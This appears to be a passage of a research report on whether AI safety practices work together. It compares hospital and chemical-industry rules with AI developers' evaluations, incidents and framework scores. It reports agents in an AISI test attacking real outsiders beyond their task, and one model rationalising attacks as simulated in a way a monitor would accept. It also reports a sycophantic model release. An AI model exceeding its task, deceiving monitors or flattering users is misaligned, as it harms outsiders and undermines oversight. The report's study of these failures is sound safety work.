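New York's results support compulsory packages more strongly than Ontario's do, and New York's inspection of patient records may be one reason. But the two rules dealt with different medical problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of inspection. It also can't show that New York was right to require every element. The results from Seymour and colleagues suggest that a rule covering only antibiotics might have achieved much of the benefit, though the researchers did not conclude that hospitals should stop giving fluid early.

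Unnecessary elements use up resources and can put patients at risk. HCPLive's *Impact of New York Sepsis Mandates* quotes an editor of the journal that published Kahn's study, who cautioned that compulsory care takes staff and money that hospitals may divert from other critically ill patients. Kahn also found that central venous catheter use rose in New York relative to the other states. Some patients may have needed the catheters, but every catheter carries the risk that the Michigan units had worked to reduce.

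### Voluntary codes and paper compliance

Researchers can often check whether a hospital patient received a treatment. Company-wide programmes are harder to observe, and a company may benefit from joining one even if it doesn't change its practices.

American chemical manufacturers started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 because the public had come to distrust the industry (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Five years earlier, a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members of the industry association committed to a set of codes of management practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. At first, the programme had no explicit penalties for companies that ignored the codes.

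In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars King and Lenox compared pollution by a trade association's members with pollution by other chemical companies. The members improved more slowly. In an interview for Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. If the association had looked only at its own members, it would have seen their pollution fall and might have credited its codes.

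Lenox describes several ways such a programme can fail. Companies with poor records may be the keenest to join, because they have the most to gain from its good name. A member may do less than it promised, since outsiders can't easily tell. And when one company's carelessness causes an accident that damages the whole industry's reputation, that company suffers only part of the harm. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

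The study compared members with non-members, so it did not test whether some codes depended on others. It is more useful as a warning about how adoption is counted. Every member had signed up to the same package, so a researcher who treated signing as adoption would have recorded that every member had adopted every code. If the members did little, the disappointing results are not evidence of how the practices would have worked together.

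The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and a compulsory security programme, with third-party checks. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) lists outside checks among the features of successful programmes, along with pressure from governments or campaigners and a way to revise the rules. If he is right, a code and an outside check are complements, because inspectors need a standard to check against and companies have a reason to follow the code when someone inspects them.

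Research on hospital computer security offers more direct evidence. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) tracks more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguishes substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds security into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it has the technology but changes little. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology was more effective where adoption was substantive, and the benefits took time to appear.

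This is a positive interaction between having a tool and changing the work around it. The weak point is that the researchers sorted the hospitals with a statistical model, using characteristics such as size, age and ownership, instead of watching staff at work. The "symbolic" hospitals may therefore have differed in other ways that made breaches more likely.

Symbolic adoption can also cause studies that rely on paper records to underestimate how much practices depend on each other. Suppose two practices prevent 100 harms per organisation when used together and none when used separately, but only half of the organisations that report each practice carry it out. If false reports of one practice are independent of false reports of the other, only a quarter of the organisations that report both carry out both. On average, those that report both then prevent 25 harms each, so the measured interaction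 is 25 instead of 100.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Michigan researchers could see an effect within months because the harm was common and staff already counted it. The units had reported 695 catheter infections a year. Hospitals used a national definition of an infection, and the people who counted them were independent of the staff who inserted the catheters. Pronovost and colleagues noted that most other patient-safety problems had no such system. AI developers have no comparable rate to reduce for a catastrophe that has never happened.

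Catheters and the ways they become infected also changed little over the 18 months of follow-up, so staff could learn the five practices once and keep using them. An AI developer may release several models in that time, each with new abilities, which was part of the problem with Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk. A bundle that suited one model may lack a practice the next model needs, or include one that no longer helps.

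Hospital 5 improved greatly with an incomplete set of measures. Leaving one practice out could harm an AI developer more than it harmed the hospital, because attackers, unlike bacteria, can look for the missing step. Hospital computer security is a closer comparison, since intruders also look for weak points.

The experience with paper compliance applies more easily to AI developers, because such compliance depends on what organisations gain from a promise and who checks it. METR's comparison of twelve developers counts what their policies contain. Responsible Care's members also had written policies, and only outside data on their pollution showed how little difference those policies had made.

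## What happens at AI developers when one practice is missing?

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against pollution data. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is a record of what they do after an outsider finds something dangerous in one of their models.

### Evaluation without a documented response

Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) and narrowed down the findings in steps. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

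| Step in the coding | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, possibly a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set in advance | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

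The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had such a response.

If developers ignored the other 86% of findings, most outside evaluation would detect problems without leading to a response, and so would prevent little harm. But the researchers would also record no response if a developer repaired a jailbreak quietly because publicity would help people exploit it, if its own staff had found the same flaw first, or if it had replaced the model before the report came out. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings recorded as having no response, the true response rate would be 57%. We can't tell from the public record whether the true rate is 14% or 57%.

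The count could also be too favorable to companies, since a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

Outsiders can sometimes make up for a developer's inaction. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action, which suggests that governments have rarely forced a developer to respond. The study did not measure harm. It covers only published reports, so it leaves out problems that evaluators raised privately and developers fixed before release. It is therefore good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether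 an evaluation had any effect, but weaker evidence about how often evaluations had none.

### A dangerous test without containment

Evaluation can also create risk. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

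Several protections were off or missing, some of them deliberately.

| Protection | During the test | What AISI announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Open access, so that agents could download tools | Fine-grained network controls, with a reason required for any access |
| Developers' cyber classifiers | Off, so that testers could measure the models' full ability | No change among the main lessons |
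| Monitoring | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the fact | Monitoring of each evaluation as it runs, able to block actions |
| Limits on scope | No specific instruction against using the open internet or deceiving people | Tests designed on the assumption that a model may exceed its task |
| Checks on the task | Faulty prompts in some runs, which made the task look impossible by the intended route | Extra checks that the intended route works |

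AISI's response was much better than its prevention. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been active for up to three days, and the quick response could not undo what they had already done. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that detection after the fact would not be enough.

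AISI is an evaluator, but developers have had similar trouble, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. Muncaster also mentions Anthropic agents that reached the open internet during testing.

Evaluation without containment may be worse than doing nothing, so none of the three risk structures quite fits the relation between them. Suppose a test yields information worth 10 but, without containment, causes an expected harm of 15 to outsiders. The test alone is then worth −5. Containment alone is worth 0, because there is no test to contain. If containment removes the harm but makes the test less realistic, reducing the value of the information to 8, the two together are worth 8. The interaction is 8 − (−5) − 0 + 0 = +13, so evaluation and containment are complements even though containment makes the test less informative.

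Most of the protections in the table cover different steps in the same sequence. An agent had to exceed its task, get past any classifier, reach the internet and avoid being stopped before it could affect anyone outside. Switching off one protection therefore made the others more valuable. AISI had a good reason to remove the classifiers, but it relied largely on the models' alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, to replace them. It had accepted open internet access with earlier, less capable models and acknowledged that it did not reconsider this quickly enough.

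Alignment training alone did not stop the attack in follow-up experiments by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026), reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet connection and edited the summary Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Such an instruction would therefore probably have been a useful but unreliable extra safeguard in July.

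The experiments also revealed a weakness that two layers may share. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the same justification. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, where the company concluded that, for this reason, its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5. Adding such a monitor would therefore protect outsiders less than its results on other cases suggest. Network controls don't depend on the model's reasoning, so they are less likely to fail at the same time.

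Evaluators also cannot replace these protections by asking a model what it would do. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

The missing protections may not have caused the incident. Internet access was open throughout, and agents stayed within scope in 112 of the 122 runs. AISI also describes its open access and disabled classifiers as common practice among evaluators. If 90 of 100 testing programmes lack live monitoring, and one programme in ten has an incident whether it has monitoring or not, nine of the ten incidents will occur without monitoring even though monitoring made no difference. To learn how much a missing practice matters, researchers also need to know how often it was missing when nothing went wrong, and published incident reports don't include that information.

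The case that containment would have helped AISI is stronger. The attack had to go through the internet, and an agent with no internet access can't contact people that way, whatever it tries. This argument doesn't require a comparison between testing programmes.

Organisations can learn from an incident and still miss a related problem. GPT-6 Astra did well in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in its own simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The tests cover different behaviour, so both results can be correct. A developer relying only on its own test would have judged the model too favourably.

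### Weak warnings and a fast rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, but some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

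The response after release was much faster. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI could detect some problems before the release and had full power to delay it, but it had no rule for turning a vague warning into a decision. In Kremer's chain of tasks, one weak step similarly limits the value of the rest. Suppose testers notice 80% of the problems that measurements miss, but managers act on only 20% of the testers' warnings about them. The company then fixes 16% of these problems before release. Perfect testers would raise this only to 20%, whereas managers who acted on every warning would raise it to 80%. To fix this step, OpenAI promised to block future launches on qualitative evidence, even when the numbers looked good.

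The trial with a small group of users was a limited form of staged release, and it made the decision worse. People tend to like flattery, so the users' approval was a poor way to detect it. A staged release needs monitoring that can detect this kind of fault.

Rollback worked even though testing had failed, which is evidence against the strong claim that safety practices work only when adopted together. But it only partly made up for the failed testing. Users had the new version for several days, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and restoring the old model could not undo the conversations they had already had.

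This fault was also easy to detect after release, because anyone could see it in an ordinary conversation and many users complained in public. But a person who obtains dangerous biological information from a model will not report it. The fast rollback of a flattering model therefore gives little reason to expect an equally fast response to rare, hidden misuse.

### Outside review that depends on the developer

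Outside reviewers can check whether a company has drawn the right conclusion from its evidence, but they need the company's help to see that evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had public difficulties with this arrangement.

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

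The public report described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the company plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

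In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, because it found it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Most of the METR team estimated that by October progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

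This case shows a weak link between detection inside the company and any response from outsiders. Anthropic's staff had noticed that they might be over the threshold, but the public report stated more firmly that they were under it. METR could correct this only because Anthropic gave it the private version, and the correction came on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report. Such a delay matters more if the models are improving quickly.

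METR also could not show readers most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If the redacted details would speed up rivals, publishing them could also increase risk. METR kept the right to reveal where redactions affected its conclusions, so readers at least knew what kind of gap there was.

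An earlier review had the opposite limitation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Access and freedom to publish probably each make the other more useful to outside readers, who learn little from evidence that reviewers aren't allowed to discuss, or from full publication by reviewers who saw little. Comparing the two reviews can't confirm this, because they covered different subjects and METR chose different methods for each.

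There are signs that Anthropic responded to review. METR (2026) published two versions of its comments on the previous risk report in May, because it expected the company to revise that report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before AI research became fully automated. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since then. On 10 November, five days after METR's second critique, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. But the company had warned earlier that month that it might meet the threshold soon. METR may have influenced Anthropic, but the order of events is also consistent with Anthropic having reached the same view by itself.

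At OpenAI, the dispute was about the people who provide information to reviewers. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the case became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI first explained the dismissals by saying that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

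The researchers dispute OpenAI's account of why it fired them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports both sides. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what information the three shared.

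Without that information, outsiders can't judge which account is right. If OpenAI is right, the company was enforcing confidentiality rules, which are part of good security. If the researchers are right, it punished people for work that outside review depends on. In either case, confidentiality rules can make outside review less valuable if staff are unsure what they may tell a reviewer. Security and outside review would then interact negatively, though not because they overlap, as two filters do. An agreed channel for sharing evidence could reduce the conflict.

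The three researchers fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues less willing to speak openly. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. METR had already released its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals can't have prevented that investigation. Any damage would be to later reviews, because reviewers would receive less evidence.

### Safeguards and security on the same day

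In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against misuse and theft together by releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a standard in its safety framework that covers both. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025), describes this as a precaution, taken because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

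As a safeguard, classifiers checked requests and answers in real time for dangerous weapons-related content. For security, Anthropic required more than one person to authorise access to the model weights and limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives staff more time to notice a theft.

These measures guard two alternative paths, and Anthropic strengthened the protections on both before opening the service to everyone. Its framework at the time required both sets of protections for such a model, but Anthropic has since withdrawn its pledge to pause unilaterally if protections fall short.

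The release is a good example of a developer acting as if the practices were complements, but it is not evidence of how much harm the combination prevented. Nobody knows how many people would have tried to misuse Opus 4, or whether anyone able to steal the weights wanted to. As with Astra, there is also no period with only one of the two practices in place for comparison. Successes like this are also as subject to selection bias as published failures, because a developer that strengthened only its filters and then had no incident would have attracted little attention.

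The protections were also less complete than the announcement implied. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". During those eleven months, a researcher counting practices would have recorded the safeguard as present. Other layers, such as refusal training, may have stopped some of the requests the classifiers missed, but better weight security could not have, because those requests came through the public service.

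## How uneven is adoption across AI developers?

The broadest comparisons of AI developers rely mainly on what the companies publish, but they cover more developers than the incident reports do and grade many practices at once. This makes them the best available data on the weak version of the bundle claim, that a developer with one safety practice is likely to have the others.

### Twelve safety frameworks, 65 criteria

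METR recorded only whether each developer's framework contained an element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how detailed and firm the same twelve developers' commitments were. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each scored from 0% to 100%. A promise that a company "may" do something scores lower than a promise that it will.

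The criteria fall into four groups that count equally. Risk identification covers which dangers a developer looks for and how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk the developer accepts and which thresholds it sets. Risk treatment covers security of the model's weights, safeguards, and regular testing of the model and its protections. Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it.

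| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
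| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Six developers have frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements, but their scores here range from 18% to 34%. Anthropic's score is almost twice Microsoft's.

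A developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow board risk committees and internal audits from older industries but mostly have not, whereas good methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. Companies other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. Companies with less capable models may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. The 54% is a sum of scores on individual criteria, so it can't show whether the provisions would work better together.

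### Lopsided profiles

Several developers are much stronger in one group of practices than in another. xAI scores 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them. Its framework lists five steps towards making a biological or chemical weapon that its models should not help with. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. On the security of model weights, xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", which earns 0%. Microsoft scores 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them. It ties specific security measures to levels of capability.

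The unevenness is greater still when one looks at individual practices.

| Practice | What the researchers scored | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Thorough and regular capability tests | Anthropic, 64% | Cohere, 0% |
| Safeguards | Measures against misuse | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 40% | 10% |
| Weight security | Measures against theft | Amazon, 74% | Naver and xAI, 0% |
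| Governance | Rules for going ahead or stopping | Six developers, 75% | Cohere and xAI, 10% |
| Incident response | Emergency and escalation procedures | NVIDIA, 75% | Five developers, 10% or less |

Naver is an extreme case of uneven adoption. It promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and it gives its board the final decision. Both commitments score 90%. But its framework describes no measures to protect model weights, so Naver could discover that a model is dangerous and have no documented plan to prevent its theft.

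### The adoption test

If developers adopt practices as a set, those with high scores in one group of practices should also have high scores in the others. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlations below use the scores in the twelve-developer table, first for all the developers and then without Anthropic and OpenAI, which have by far the highest overall scores.

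| Pair of groups | All 12 developers | Without Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and analysis | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Treatment and governance | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Identification and treatment | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Analysis and treatment | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Identification and governance | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Analysis and governance | 0.37 | 0.11 |

All six correlations are positive, as the weak version of the bundle claim predicts. The two highest are between identifying and analysing risks, and between treating and governing them. The four correlations between understanding risks (the first pair) and acting on them (the second pair) are lower. This is not what we would expect if finding a danger is worth little unless someone acts on it, since developers that are good at understanding risks should then also be good at acting on them.

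Twelve developers is also a very small sample. At that size, two unrelated sets of scores would show a correlation stronger than about 0.58, positive or negative, one time in twenty by chance. Only the first two correlations are stronger than that.

Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation between understanding risk and acting on it almost disappears. This isn't a reason to exclude them. If practices are complements, we would expect some developers to adopt nearly all of them and others very few, and these two may be the ones that adopt nearly all. Removing the highest scorers also tends to weaken any correlation, because the remaining scores are closer together. Still, a pattern that depends so much on two companies is weak evidence about the whole industry.

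Part of the 0.91 correlation may come from how the researchers scored the frameworks. One researcher first scored identification, analysis and treatment, another first scored governance, and then two others checked everything. A good general impression of a framework could have raised several of the first researcher's scores at once. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because the same researcher scored treatment, which correlates only moderately with identification and analysis, and the 0.75 correlation is between groups that different people scored first. The criteria also overlap in substance, since a developer that has worked out how an attack would unfold can more easily set a threshold for it.

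The four groups also don't match the six safety practices. One group, risk treatment, combines evaluation, safeguards and weight security, so we can't tell from these correlations whether developers with good evaluations also have good security. Even a correlation of 1 wouldn't prove that the practices are complements, because a rich or well-run developer might do more of everything.

Some of the scores are out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. Its one-point lead over OpenAI is based on that version. The company earned 50% on the criterion about halting development, partly for a commitment to pause training that it weakened in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

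### Nine developers in six domains

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of evidence. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the latest edition, published in July, its staff assessed 37 indicators using evidence gathered up to 3 June, including model documentation, research papers, test results, news reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts then gave each developer a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

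The experts graded the companies against fixed standards instead of ranking them, but each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
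|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
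| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain for each of the top four developers. It covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

These grades are much more closely correlated across domains than SaferAI's scores are. With letter grades converted to points, the correlations between domains range from 0.60 to 0.97, and ten of the 15 are 0.85 or higher. The other five, from 0.60 to 0.79, all involve current harms, the domain that depends most on how models behave and how companies handle incidents. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed in risk assessment but got a C- for current harms, partly because Alibaba's models did better on safety tests than reviewers expected.

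The stronger clustering is partly due to the choice of companies. Four of the nine have no published safety framework, whereas SaferAI studied only companies that had one. Including developers with almost nothing to grade widens the spread of scores, which tends to raise correlations.

Reviewers' general opinions of the developers are another possible reason. Seven reviewers covered six domains, and although not all of them graded every domain, the same person could grade a developer in several. Someone who generally trusts Anthropic or distrusts xAI might let that opinion affect more than one grade. Outsiders can't check for this because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

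The index also includes some indicators that are not safety practices in the sense used here, such as whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could have excellent evaluations and security and still disagree with that policy.

The top score has hardly changed over the past year. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 2.67 in that year's winter edition and 2.66 in July 2026. Scores near the bottom have varied more. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, with an F for its safety framework each time. The panel and the indicators changed little between the last two editions, so either DeepSeek became much less careful in seven months or scores based on so little evidence are unreliable.

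Both sources rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five developers they share, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead on broader evidence. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index's domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. However, the institute's own reviewers gave the grades, and they took account of newer policies, including Anthropic's from April 2026.

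### Published commitments and actual practice

Safety practices can appear to cluster simply because some companies don't publish what they do. Suppose there are eight developers. Two carry out both evaluation and incident response, two only evaluation, two only incident response and two neither, so developers with one practice are no more likely to have the other. In each pair, one developer publishes everything it does and the other publishes nothing. A researcher who treats silence as absence will count one developer with both practices, one with only evaluation, one with only incident response and five with neither.

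| Practices | Actual number of developers | Number on record |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only evaluation | 2 | 1 |
| Only incident response | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 |

Half of the developers actually have incident response, whether or not they evaluate their models. In published records, half of the developers with evaluation are recorded as having incident response, but only one in six of those without evaluation are. The two practices seem to go together in these records because companies that publish nothing appear to have neither.

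The index's grades depend partly on what companies disclose. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and three of them received the only three failing overall grades. These companies may have few safety practices or may just disclose few. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators, so a company that declines loses credit for that as well as the chance to provide evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of large general-purpose models became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before. A fall in grades could therefore mean that companies disclosed less while doing the same amount of safety work.

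Weight security is especially hard to grade because developers rarely disclose how well they protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute did not assess it for that reason. SaferAI scored it, but only from the descriptions in developers' frameworks. Amazon came first with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. A company with equally good security that withheld the details from potential thieves would have scored much lower.

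A developer's documents can also make it look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a similar gap at Meta, which had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

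Models' test results can differ from what developers' frameworks suggest. Google DeepMind's commitments on safeguards tie with Anthropic's and OpenAI's for the highest score, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 and did not break those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

A change in a framework is equally hard to interpret. Google DeepMind once wrote that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, after further testing and changes to its analysis of threats. It now writes that it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. SaferAI lowered the company's score, which is fair for a study of commitments. But the new wording doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's staff still update their safety cases as often as before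 or have stopped.

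## Does dependence between practices explain the uneven adoption?

Dependence between practices can explain uneven adoption only if it affects what developers themselves gain from adopting them. A developer pays for each practice, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people. Economists call the developer's own gain from a practice its private value and the total gain to everyone its social value.

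Suppose evaluation and incident response each cost a developer 20, and together prevent far more harm than either does alone. The developer's own benefit is a good reputation, and it earns most of that from the first practice it adopts.

| Practices in place | Harm prevented | Developer's benefit | Developer's cost | Developer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
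| Both | 100 | 35 | 40 | −5 |

The interaction is 80 in harm prevented (100 − 10 − 10 + 0) but −25 in the developer's benefit (35 − 30 − 30 + 0). The practices are complements for the public and substitutes for the developer, which does best by adopting only one. A researcher would find uneven adoption and might wrongly conclude that the practices don't depend on each other.

If large customers bought only from developers with a complete set of practices, developers would tend to adopt the whole set, even if each practice prevented the same amount of harm with or without the others.

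Developers have some private reasons to be careful. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Felstead (2025) adds in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that safety can be profitable if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation, but that a race between developers may distort this calculation.

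### Six possible explanations

Dependence between practices has at least five rivals as an explanation, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Why a developer would adopt a practice | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | It pays more alongside the others | Developers have nearly all practices or very few, and add several at once |
| Resources | The company can afford it | Adoption rises steadily with size |
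| Exposure | The company's models have become more dangerous | Adoption follows capability |
| Competition | Rivals bear the same cost | Developers tighten or retreat together |
| Visibility | Outsiders can see it and reward it | Cheap, public practices come first |
| Regulation | A law requires it, or soon will | Changes bunch around deadlines |

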